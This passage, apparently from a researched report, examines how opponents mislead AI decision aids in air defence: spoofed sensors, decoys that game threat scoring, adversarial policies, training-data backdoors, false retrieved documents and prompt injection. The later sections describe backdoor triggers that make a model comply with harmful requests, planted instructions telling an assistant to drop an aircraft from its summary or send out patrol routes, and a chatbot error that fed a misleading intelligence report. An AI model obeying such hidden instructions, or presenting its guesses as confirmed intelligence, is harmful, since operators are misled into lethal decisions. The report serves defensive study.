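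| Reports from the three sources | No cap | Capped at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All favour hostile 4 to 1 | 94 | 94 |
| One is deceived and reports 1 to 100 | 4 | 50 |
| Two are deceived and report 1 to 100 | 0.01 | 6 |
| All report 1 to 4 for an airliner | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One is deceived and reports 100 to 1 for the airliner | 61 | 6 |

The cap protects an airliner as well as exposes an attacker, but it fails when the opponent deceives two of the three sources. It also weakens genuine evidence. If a friendly aircraft returns fast and straight toward the base, its speed and heading might each favour hostile by 4 to 1, while a correct coded reply might favour friendly by 1,000 to 1. Without the cap, that reply would lower the probability that the aircraft is hostile to 0.4 percent, but with the cap the probability stays at 50 percent. Designers should therefore set a separate cap for each source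 based on how hard it is to forge, with a tight limit for an open broadcast and a loose one for a reply that requires a secret key.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Suppose two displays show the same false ADS-B broadcast and the aid treats them as separate sources, each favouring hostile by 4 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the aid calculates an 80 percent probability that the aircraft is hostile. Counting the broadcast once would give only 50 percent. Capping each display's ratio would not help, because neither exceeds the cap. The aid has to record where each report came from.

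### Votes and overlapping intervals

Voting is simpler, since each sensor gives a label and the majority wins. If every sensor that the opponent hasn't deceived is right, the vote still gives the correct label when one of three sensors is deceived, or two of five.

Honest sensors also make mistakes. Suppose each of three sensors misses 10 percent of hostile aircraft, and the misses are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two sensors miss:

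3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

If the opponent deceives one sensor, both others have to be right, and the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, which is worse than relying on a single sensor that has not been deceived. With five sensors, one of them deceived, the miss rate is about 5 percent.

An aid could instead raise an alarm whenever any sensor detects something. An opponent would then have to blind all three to hide an aircraft, but could cause a false alarm by deceiving one. A force that fears a surprise attack more than wasted effort might accept the risk of false alarms, at least for alerts that only prompt a person to look.

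For measurements such as distance, interval fusion gives a firmer guarantee. Each sensor reports a range of values that should contain the true one. Suppose one accurate sensor reports that an aircraft is 40.0 to 40.4 kilometres away, another reports 40.2 to 40.6, and a deceived sensor reports 43.0 to 43.4. Averaging the midpoints gives 41.3 kilometres, almost a kilometre too far. If the designers assume that at most one sensor is wrong, the software keeps only the values that lie in at least two intervals. Here those values run from 40.2 to 40.4 kilometres, so the false report has no effect on the result.

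A less extreme false reading works better for the opponent. If the deceived sensor reports 40.5 to 40.9 kilometres, its interval overlaps one from an undeceived sensor, and the combined estimate widens to 40.2 to 40.6 kilometres. The estimate is now less precise, but the opponent cannot push it outside the values the undeceived sensors allow.

In general, with n sensors of which up to f may be deceived, the software keeps the values that lie in at least n − f intervals and reports the span from the lowest to the highest. The true value is always among them, because every correct interval contains it. At most f of the intervals around any kept value can be false, so at least n − 2f are correct, which is more than zero if the opponent has deceived fewer than half the sensors. If the opponent has deceived fewer than a third, at least one correct interval contains both ends of the result, so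 the result is no wider than that interval. Guaranteeing this limit when one sensor is deceived therefore takes four sensors, whereas a vote needs three.

The guarantee depends on the designers' guess about f and on the honest sensors' intervals containing the true value. Jamming can undermine it without any false report. If noise makes the honest measurements less precise, their intervals must widen, which gives a false report more room to mislead.

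### Sensors that fail together

All these rules depend on the number of sensors, but that number means little if one trick deceives several of them. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to a single type of sensor, so that a printed patch would not fool radar or a radio receiver. This is reasonable for paint, but a change of shape can alter both a camera's image and the measurements from lidar, which maps surfaces with laser pulses. A camera and lidar together therefore give less protection against a false wing or a large decoy than against a coat of paint.

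Sensors can fail together even without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues analyse a fatal accident from March 2018, when an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car had radar, lidar and a camera, but two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed.

The car's software also discarded the record of the woman's earlier movement each time it changed its label for her, which it did at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. US investigators reported that a later version, which kept the earlier positions when a label changed, would have prevented the collision.

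An opponent could easily exploit the same fault in an air defence aid by making the label flicker, which would keep resetting the track. Zhang and colleagues recommend that fusion software maintain its own list of objects and try to match every new detection to one of them, whatever the current label. The software would then keep tracking an object's position even when the object's identity is uncertain.

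Another suggested defense is to run detectors at several image scales, because a patch that works at one size usually fails at others. If the detectors disagree, the aid can refer the image to a person. This adds some diversity without a new sensor, though all the detectors still depend on one camera.

Diversity can reduce accuracy. In the experiment with the small image classifier, Zhang and colleagues divided the training data among three models so that the defender could switch to another if an opponent stole one. Under an attack by someone who knew nothing about the model, these models were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the data, because each had learned from too little. Sensors that measure different physical effects avoid this problem if each has enough data of its own, but they cost more to buy, maintain and connect.

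Different sensors also tend to share a network. An intruder who can change reports after they leave the sensors could alter all of them consistently, and the fused result would look unusually reliable.

### Physics, flight plans and secret keys

An aid can also test a report against facts that are hard to fake. If a track moves 12 kilometres in eight seconds, its speed is 1,500 metres a second, and it is not an airliner even if its broadcast identifies it as one. A real airliner should also return a radar echo.

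A receiver can also check the direction a signal comes from. An aircraft 20 kilometres away at a height of 10 kilometres should appear about 27 degrees above the horizon. If its signal arrives from ground level, something is wrong. Longo and colleagues consider this check one of the two most practical defences for TCAS, because airlines could add it to one aircraft at a time. An attacker would then need an antenna above the aircraft to produce a false "descend" instruction, and this would rule out almost every attack from the ground.

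The other defence uses the Doppler effect, the slight change in a signal's frequency when the sender and receiver move toward or away from each other. A receiver can use this change to estimate how fast the distance between them is changing, then compare that with the reported movement. An attacker would have to imitate the right frequency change as well as the right position. Neither check makes deception impossible, and noisy measurements will sometimes make a real aircraft look suspect. This is a serious problem for TCAS because its designers prefer a false alarm to failing to warn of a collision.

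Flight plans provide a check that doesn't depend on sensors. An aircraft that matches a filed plan is more likely to be the airliner it claims to be. But an opponent may be able to see the plan and fly the same route, so a match should only modestly lower the estimated odds that the aircraft is hostile. In wartime, many legitimate flights divert or have no plan on file, so a mismatch should prompt a question before any other action.

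Authenticated identification relies on a secret key. The defender sends a challenge, and only equipment with the key can calculate the correct reply. An opponent can't reuse a recorded reply if the next challenge is different. A correct reply is therefore much stronger evidence of identity than an open broadcast, which anyone can copy.

Adding authentication to an existing civilian system is difficult. The TCAS standard requires equipment to accept any correctly addressed message, and thousands of aircraft would need changes before a receiver could safely ignore unauthenticated messages. Until then, an attacker could pose as an older aircraft. Longo and colleagues mention discussions about adding room for authentication to the radio messages while keeping them compatible with older equipment.

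A correct key doesn't prove that a message is accurate or that its sender is friendly. A friendly aircraft whose satellite navigation an opponent has spoofed will send an authentic message containing the wrong position. Distance-bounding protocols, which Longo and colleagues cite from other fields, partly address this by timing the reply so that a distant sender can't pretend to be close. But if an opponent captures working equipment with a valid key, a hostile aircraft can answer correctly. The looser the cap on that source's influence, the more weight the aid will then give the reply over radar and camera data that indicate an attack.

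## Steering the recommendation: decoys and predictable choices

An opponent can get a bad recommendation out of an aid without hiding an aircraft or forging a signal. The aid infers danger partly from how an aircraft behaves, which the opponent controls. If the opponent can predict which behaviour scores highest, it can fly cheap decoys that way and fly its real attackers in ways that score low. The aid then recommends shooting at the decoys, even though every sensor reading is correct.

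### How an aid scores threats and assigns weapons

A threat score usually combines what an aircraft could do with what it seems to intend. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) lists common evidence for each. An aircraft's type and weapons indicate its capability, its heading and altitude indicate its intent, and its speed can indicate both.

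Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, built such a scorer for a simulated air defence system. Its inputs are range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type of aircraft and presumed mission. One rule gives a low score to a distant, slow, high-flying aircraft on reconnaissance, and another gives a high score to a close, fast, low-flying one on a strike mission. Covering every combination would take 1,215 rules, so Das wrote only a few and let the software interpolate the rest. In the simulation, a cargo aircraft that was close and seemed to be attacking outranked a distant fighter. This ranking is sensible protection against a surprise attack, but it also means that an aircraft's behaviour can outweigh its type.

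The aid then decides which weapons to use against which targets. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard form of this problem:

minimise the sum over targets i of [ aᵢ × (1 − pᵢ₁)^xᵢ₁ × (1 − pᵢ₂)^xᵢ₂ × … ]

aᵢ is the value of target i, which for a defender can be the damage the target would do. Each p is the chance that one weapon of a given type hits the target, and each x is the number of those weapons fired at it. If the shots are independent, the product of the terms after aᵢ is the chance that they all miss. The aid can't assign more weapons of any type than the force has.

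*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a language model to this problem and notes that it is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. If each of 20 interceptors can go to any of 20 tracks, there are about 10²⁶ possible assignments, so aids often compute a good approximation instead. Even a perfect solution depends on the accuracy of a and p. In *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009), the hit probabilities and a measure of lethality come from libraries of known threats and weapons, so a wrong type label could distort both.

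### Three attackers and three decoys

Suppose three attackers and three decoys approach a base that has four interceptors. Each attacker does 10 units of damage if it gets through, and the decoys do none. Each interceptor succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the base has to launch all four at once.

If the aid ranks the tracks correctly, it sends two interceptors at one attacker and one at each of the others. The expected damage is

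10 × (0.2² + 0.2 + 0.2) = 4.4

Now suppose the decoys fly fast and low toward the base while the attackers fly slowly along an ordinary route. The aid estimates that each decoy could do 10 units of damage and each attacker 5. By its own figures, a first shot at a decoy prevents 8 units, a first shot at an attacker prevents 4, and a second shot at a decoy prevents 1.6. It therefore sends three interceptors at the decoys and the last one at an attacker, and the expected damage is

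10 × (0.2 + 1 + 1) = 22

If the crew ignored the aid and picked four of the six tracks at random, each attacker would have a two-thirds chance of drawing an interceptor. The expected damage would be

3 × 10 × (1 − 2/3 × 0.8) = 14

A deceived ranking is therefore worse than no ranking. The ranking would still be worth following if the deception worked less than about 55 percent of the time, because the average damage would stay below 14. An opponent who can predict the scores may succeed much more often than that. The damage could also rise from 22 to the full 30 if the aid valued the attackers at less than 2 units each, because it would then fire all four interceptors at decoys.

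Some safety requirements make the opponent's job easier. Norkin adds a rule for targets that the defender must hit with near certainty, such as a missile that might carry a nuclear warhead. If each shot has an 80 percent chance of hitting, the defender needs three interceptors to reach a required hit probability of 99 percent. A single decoy that looks like such a missile would use up three of the four interceptors and leave one for the three attackers, so the expected damage would again be 22.

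### Opponents that win by playing badly

A learned policy has no written scoring rule for an opponent to read, but the opponent can train a second policy, called an adversarial policy, to find behaviour that the first handles badly.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained policies to defeat specific opponents in contests between simulated humanoid robots. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through self-play, meaning practice against earlier versions of its opponent, and an ordinary blocker beat it 47 percent of the time. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 percent as much practice as the runner had received. The new blocker won 86 percent of the time. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the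 runner fell over without being touched.

Seeing the blocker upset the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position, the runner won 99 percent of contests against that blocker but lost more often to ordinary blockers. Strangeness alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the time.

Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 percent. The researchers then trained another adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. This new adversary had to trip the runner, which suggests that the retraining had removed the original weakness. But the retraining also made the runner worse against ordinary blockers. Even when they were included in the retraining, they beat it 57 percent of the time, up from just under half.

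A much stronger player can have the same kind of weakness. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

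Letting KataGo search longer before each move helped only partly. When it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

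- Against the version trained on ring positions, an adapted adversary won 92 percent of games after using 8 percent as much computing as the defence.
- The researchers trained another version through nine rounds of attack and defence. It beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 90 percent of games using 26 percent as much computing.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design. It lost 78 percent of games.

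These defences did make attacks harder. One adversary that beat the nine-round version 81 percent of the time won only 4 percent of games when the program searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack, so the difficulty comes from attackers who adapt. They suggest that training against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work.

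### From games to air combat

The adversaries in these experiments made only legal moves and sent no false data. They won by leading skilled opponents into situations that the opponents' training had not covered well. If an air force trains a policy by having it play against copies of itself in a simulator, the policy could have similar gaps, and a high average score would not reveal them.

The win rates are a poor guide to air combat, however. The researchers could run as many contests as they needed against a copy of the defender that never changed. An opposing air force may get only a few flights and could lose an aircraft on each one. Aircraft also have less freedom than a robot that can win by lying down. In a sumo contest, where falling over meant losing, Gleave and colleagues' adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three policies they tested. An attacking aircraft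 faces similar limits because its fuel and speed are limited and it must reach a target. A decoy has fewer limits because it doesn't have to hit anything or return.

In other respects, air combat is harder for the defender than Go, where both players see the whole board. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022), a US Army research report, notes that advances in AI reasoning came largely from games with perfectly known states and little deception. DARPA's *AIR* programme, which is developing software for air combat beyond visual range, lists larger engagements, uncertain knowledge of the adversary and deceptive effects among the problems that earlier research avoided.

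### Approximating a model by watching it

An opponent without a copy of the aid can still watch how the defender responds to each flight. With enough examples, it can train a substitute model to predict those responses, which researchers call model extraction, and then look for weaknesses in the substitute without risking more aircraft.

The substitute doesn't have to be exact, because attacks can transfer between policies as they do between classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that, in Atari video games, inputs designed to mislead one policy also interfered with others trained for the same task. In Go, Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games against two programs it had never trained against. But a human expert who studied its games learned its strategy and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot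 on a public server.

The number of flights an opponent needs depends on how complicated and consistent the responses are. If a response depended on one fixed speed threshold, a handful of flights could locate it closely. Das's scorer has six interacting inputs, so imitating it would take many more. The opponent also sees only the final response, which depends on the crew's judgement and the current alert level as well as the aid's advice. If the same flight draws a response about half the time, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 flights.

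In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) write that an attacker could infer a drone's navigation policy from unencrypted ADS-B broadcasts. They did not demonstrate this, and their simulated attacks assumed the attacker already knew the policy.

A defender can reveal less by giving every unidentified flight the same visible response, such as sending up two fighters, whatever score the aid gives it. When nobody is probing, this wastes fuel and flying hours on harmless aircraft.

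### Planning for an opponent who knows the plan

An aid that plans for the average case weights each possibility by how likely it seems. In the interceptor example, suppose the designers put the chance of deception at 10 percent. Following the ranking then gives an average damage of 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 22 = 6.2, well below the 14 from choosing at random. But the opponent decides how often to attempt deception, and it has an incentive to repeat one that works.

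Worst-case planning assumes that the opponent will choose whatever hurts the plan most:

choose the plan that minimises [ the maximum expected damage over the opponent's choices ]

If the opponent can control the ranking completely, the best plan by this standard is to pick four of the six tracks at random. The expected damage is then 14 whatever the opponent does. A fixed choice of four tracks is worse, because an opponent who predicted it could place two attackers among the skipped tracks and raise the damage to 22. When the ranking is correct, however, picking at random raises the damage from 4.4 to 14. The aid must also pick only from tracks that a person has already accepted as targets, or it could send interceptors at airliners.

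An aid should randomise which tracks it engages but still spread its interceptors evenly over them. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that spreading identical interceptors evenly over identical threats leaves the fewest threats on average. With 21 interceptors, 10 threats and an 80 percent success rate, an even spread misses 3.7 percent of the threats. Letting each interceptor pick a threat at random misses 17.4 percent, because several may pick the same one. In the example with decoys, picking at random in this way would leave damage of 16.9 instead of 14.

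Hong's threats are all real and equally dangerous. When targets differ in value, designers can borrow a method from security games, which mathematically model a defender with too few resources to guard everything and an attacker who watches before choosing a target. Suppose one missile battery can fully protect either an airfield worth 10 units or a fuel depot worth 5. If the aid always recommends the airfield, an observant opponent destroys the depot and the defender loses 5. If the battery instead protects the airfield with probability c and the depot otherwise, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − c) when the opponent attacks the airfield and 5 × c when it attacks the depot. The two losses are equal, at about 3.3, when c is 2/3.

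Knowing the probabilities doesn't help the opponent here, as long as it can't see where the battery is that day. But if the opponent always attacks the airfield, always defending it would lose nothing, while the random defence would still lose 3.3. A crew may also find it hard to trust an aid that gives different advice in identical situations.

A crew loses less by randomising its choices when several options are almost equally good. Hung and colleagues suggest that, under uncertainty, an aid may be more useful if it shows a range of near-optimal solutions instead of a single optimum. The crew could then vary its choices within that range to become less predictable.

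### Keeping interceptors in reserve

Holding some interceptors in reserve gives the defender time to find out which tracks are real. Suppose the base fires two interceptors at the top-ranked tracks and holds the other two until a camera can distinguish attackers from decoys. The late shots have only a 60 percent chance of success because less time remains, and the crew can't check whether the early shots hit. The table gives the expected damage for this plan and the earlier ones.

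| Plan | Ranking correct | Ranking deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking | 4.4 | 22 |
| Follow it half the time, otherwise choose at random | 9.2 | 18 |
| Choose four tracks at random | 14 | 14 |
| Hold two interceptors back | 5.6 | 18 |

Holding two back does as well under deception as following the ranking half the time, and it gives up much less when the ranking is correct. It beats always following the ranking once the chance of deception exceeds about 23 percent. An opponent who can also fool the camera removes this advantage. The reserve is also useless if the attackers arrive too quickly for a second launch.

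If the crew can see whether each shot hit, holding an interceptor in reserve can help even without deception. Norkin calculates that firing one interceptor at a time until one hits takes fewer than 1/p shots on average, or fewer than 1.25 at an 80 percent success rate. In the example, the base could fire once at each of the three real attackers, check the results and then fire the fourth interceptor at a survivor. If that last shot is still 80 percent effective, the expected damage falls from 4.4 to 2.1.

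An aid may never suggest holding interceptors in reserve if its calculation gives unused ones no value. One version of Norkin's problem adds the cost of each weapon used to the damage. If an interceptor costs the equivalent of 2 units of damage, the aid will not recommend firing the fourth one at an attacker already engaged, because that shot prevents only 1.6 units. But setting the cost too high would leave attackers unengaged, and decoys that look dangerous enough would still draw fire.

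### Switching among several policies

A policy trained for the worst case may be too cautious against a weak attack and unprepared for a different one. Panda and Guo therefore trained several policies for a simulated drone that has to reach a destination without hitting moving obstacles. During training, an adversary controlled part of each action:

action = (1 − α) × drone's choice + α × adversary's choice

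The drone learned to get the best result while the adversary learned to make it as bad as possible. The researchers trained one policy for each α of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and also kept an ordinary policy. The policy trained with an α of 0.3 usually held up best, but the one trained with 0.2 did better at one attack strength.

Their software chooses a policy based on how well each has coped with recent attacks. For each policy, it draws a random value from the range of success rates that the policy's record makes plausible, then uses the policy with the highest draw. It gradually discounts old results, so a policy that failed earlier gets another chance when the attack changes.

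Panda and Guo tested the method in 100 simulated flights with four moving obstacles, while an attacker altered the drone's inputs. They report that it earned an average reward 50 percent higher than the robust methods they compared it with, mainly because its paths were shorter. The gain in safety was smaller, with about 5 percent more conflict-free flights than adversarial training and 10 percent more than another robust method. The 5 percent difference is at most five flights in 100, which could be chance. The number of conflicts also varied less with adversarial training.

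The method scores a policy by comparing its estimates of future reward on clean and attacked inputs. A simulator can supply both, but a drone under a real attack has no clean inputs, so it would need another way to judge how well each policy is working. An opponent who understood the switching rule might also try to steer the drone toward its weakest policy.

The reported tests covered only flights under attack, so they don't measure how switching between policies affects performance on an ordinary flight. Switching probably reduces performance somewhat, because the random draws will sometimes select a policy that is too cautious for the conditions. The policies trained against a stronger adversary also earned more variable rewards during training. An air force would have to train, test and maintain every policy in the set, including those it rarely uses.

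## Language-model aids: corrupted data and hidden instructions

An opponent can also influence a language-model aid by writing some of the messages, intelligence reports and web pages it reads.

### How an assistant puts an answer together

Suppose a battle manager asks an assistant what is known about an aircraft approaching from the east and what the options are. Search software finds the documents that best match the question in a store of reports, messages and old assessments. It passes them to the language model, which drafts a summary and some courses of action. If its designers have connected it to other tools, the assistant can also query the air picture, send a message or file a report.

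To find matches, the search software usually turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then ranks the documents by

similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (length of q × length of d)

where q is the question's list and d is a document's. This measures whether a document is about the right subject, not whether it is true. A false report about an aircraft in the east might score 0.9. A true report about an ally's training schedule, which would explain the flight, might score 0.4 and never reach the model.

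The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the operator's question and the documents. The model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each according to

P(next token | all tokens so far)

Nothing in this formula separates instructions from information. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to follow the operator's instructions rather than any in the documents. But the markers are tokens too, and following the operator is only a learned tendency, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

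Databases once had a similar weakness, because text that someone typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and text separately, so that the database never runs the text. This fix doesn't work for a language model, which receives its commands and the documents it reads as a single stream of text. The model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because a captured enemy order consists of instructions that the assistant has to understand and report without carrying them out.

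### A backdoor from 250 documents

Much of language models' training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers on data poisoning assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

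The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The largest were trained on 260 billion tokens. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

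The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −average of log P(each token | the tokens before it) )

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. A share of 0.1 percent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

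One likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so extra clean data does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples.

Two other experiments gave similar results. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The other tested fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. The trigger made a Llama model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

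The fine-tuned model still behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary acceptance test would probably miss the backdoor. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible three-word triggers.

The study is weaker evidence about the attacks that would most worry an air force. A crew would quickly notice gibberish, although they could still lose the use of the assistant at a bad moment. An opponent would gain more from a backdoor that lowered the threat ranking of one type of aircraft, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models receive, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. A 13-billion-parameter model is also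 small by current standards.

Military users may inherit such a backdoor from a commercial model. A former senior US official describes internal government tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. An opponent could also insert a backdoor by infiltrating the contractors from whom developers often buy fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning web data.

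Defenders have one advantage against poisoning because the attacker has to act first. Developers can inspect the data and the finished model before anyone uses it, and they can tolerate losing many harmless documents to a filter. In this experiment, a filter that removed 60 percent of the 250 poisoned documents would have left only 100, too few to work. But an opponent could publish 2,500, and the filter would then have to remove 96 percent to leave 100. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model a chosen response without that response appearing in the training data, so filtering can't be the only defence.

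### False documents in the store

An adversary can plant a false document in the assistant's store without access to the model's training. The document might be a web post that the software collects automatically, a fake radio message that a listening station records, or an ally's report that repeats a rumour. The assistant can use it once the search software has indexed it.

The number of false documents again matters more than their share of the store. In a store of 100,000 documents, the model might read only the five that best match a query. If three of those five are false reports, they make up 0.003 percent of the store but 60 percent of what the model reads. The model may treat them as three sources that agree, even if one person wrote them all.

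True documents can mislead in the same way once they are out of date, even if no opponent has planted anything. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter in which three US senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on old geographical data during a strike in Minab, Iran. The senators' material does not independently establish this.

An assistant can also contaminate its own document store. If it writes a report containing an error and someone files that report, the assistant may later retrieve it and present the error as evidence. Removing a false document is easier than removing a backdoor because it doesn't require retraining the model, but someone must first find the document and everything written from it.

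### The Chinese cargo ship

A false claim nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese cargo ship, CNN reported in September 2026 (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

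Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises CNN's account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

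This account comes from unnamed sources. Four of them told CNN that the military had moved toward intercepting the ship, and two described the preparations to board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attributes the second remark to a different source, which makes the claim look better supported than it is.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the manifest intelligence originated, did not respond to its questions. The three senators asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the case. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two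 House Democrats also cited the near-miss in a letter to the president. These letters rely on public reporting, so they don't confirm the near-miss. None of the accounts suggests that an opponent deceived the chatbot.

The second use of AI, to reformat the chatbot's answer, may have mattered as much as the first because it made a guess look like checked intelligence. Someone reading a chatbot's answer directly can at least see where it came from. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian retelling of CNN's report, describes the standard format as one that military officials trust. The published accounts do not specify whether the analyst used the same chatbot or a second tool for the reformatting, and TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through.

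According to Știrile ProTV, one of CNN's sources said that such hallucinations were not isolated, but gave no rate. Even a low rate would matter because the US military now uses these tools so widely. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. At one serious false claim per 100,000 answers, 20 million prompts would produce 200 such claims. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether GenAI.mil was the tool used in the ship case.

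### Recording where each claim came from

A record of origin might have exposed the mistake earlier. For every claim in a report, the software would store the source document, the relevant passage, its date, and whether a person or a model drew the conclusion. An officer reading about the ship would have seen something like "nuclear components: chatbot's inference from the manifest, not reviewed".

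Ordinary software should write this record, because the language model can cite a document that doesn't support the claim. The software can copy the passage directly from the store and attach the label, and it should keep the label when someone summarises or reformats the text. The operator still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, but that takes much less time than searching for the passage. A written account of the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the record, since models often leave out the hint that changed their answer.

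If an officer isn't cleared to read an intercepted message, the software could still indicate that a claim depends on that single intercept and name someone who can check it. A record of each report's sources can't reveal that an original source was lying, but it does let investigators find every report that used a document they later discover is false.

### Independent confirmation

Origin records also stop people from counting the same evidence twice. An officer who saw both the chatbot's answer and the formal report based on it could take them for two sources, although both came from one guess. An aid makes the same mistake when it treats one false broadcast on two displays as two sources.

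A second chatbot reading the same documents would add little, since it would receive the same false report and might have been trained on much of the same text. A person who reads the original manifest can catch a model's misreading, but not a forged manifest. Evidence that doesn't depend on the manifest, such as port records or photographs of the loading, would be better confirmation. For an aircraft, this evidence could be a radar measurement or a correct reply to a coded challenge.

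Confirmation takes time, which a crew facing an aircraft eight minutes away may not have. Designers can limit the requirement to claims that would change the decision. If an assistant's summary contains 30 claims and only the aircraft's identity affects whether to fire, the crew needs to confirm only that claim.

### Instructions hidden in the text

Unlike false documents, which mislead an assistant about the world, prompt injection changes what the assistant tries to do. Suppose an opponent broadcasts a message that includes an instruction for any AI system reading it to leave a certain aircraft out of its summary, and a listening station transcribes the message. If the model follows the instruction, the battle manager gets a fluent summary with one aircraft missing. An assistant that can use tools could do more damage, for example by sending patrol routes to an outside address or filing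 a false report.

Intelligence work includes reading intercepted messages and public posts, so an air force can't keep an opponent's text away from the assistant without defeating its purpose.

Many proposed defences rely on the model or a filter to recognise malicious text. Developers can train a second model to flag it, fine-tune the assistant for one narrow task so that it is less likely to follow other instructions, or repeat the operator's request after the untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapted to such defences could bypass them, both for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules.

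This is partly because a defender can inspect what a poisoning attacker has already done, but has to deploy a prompt-injection filter first, and the attacker can then design text to get past it. Image classifiers have the same problem, and many of their defences also failed once researchers tailored attacks to those defences.

A high detection rate offers less protection than it seems to. If a filter catches 99 percent of attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

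1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300. An attacker who learns from each failure would probably need fewer. If the aid uses a commercial model and filter, an opponent may be able to buy both and practise in private, so the defender would see only the attack that works.

Filters are still worth having because they require few resources and stop careless attacks. But designers should assume that some hidden instructions will reach the model and limit what the model can do when it follows one.

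### Separating the reader from the planner

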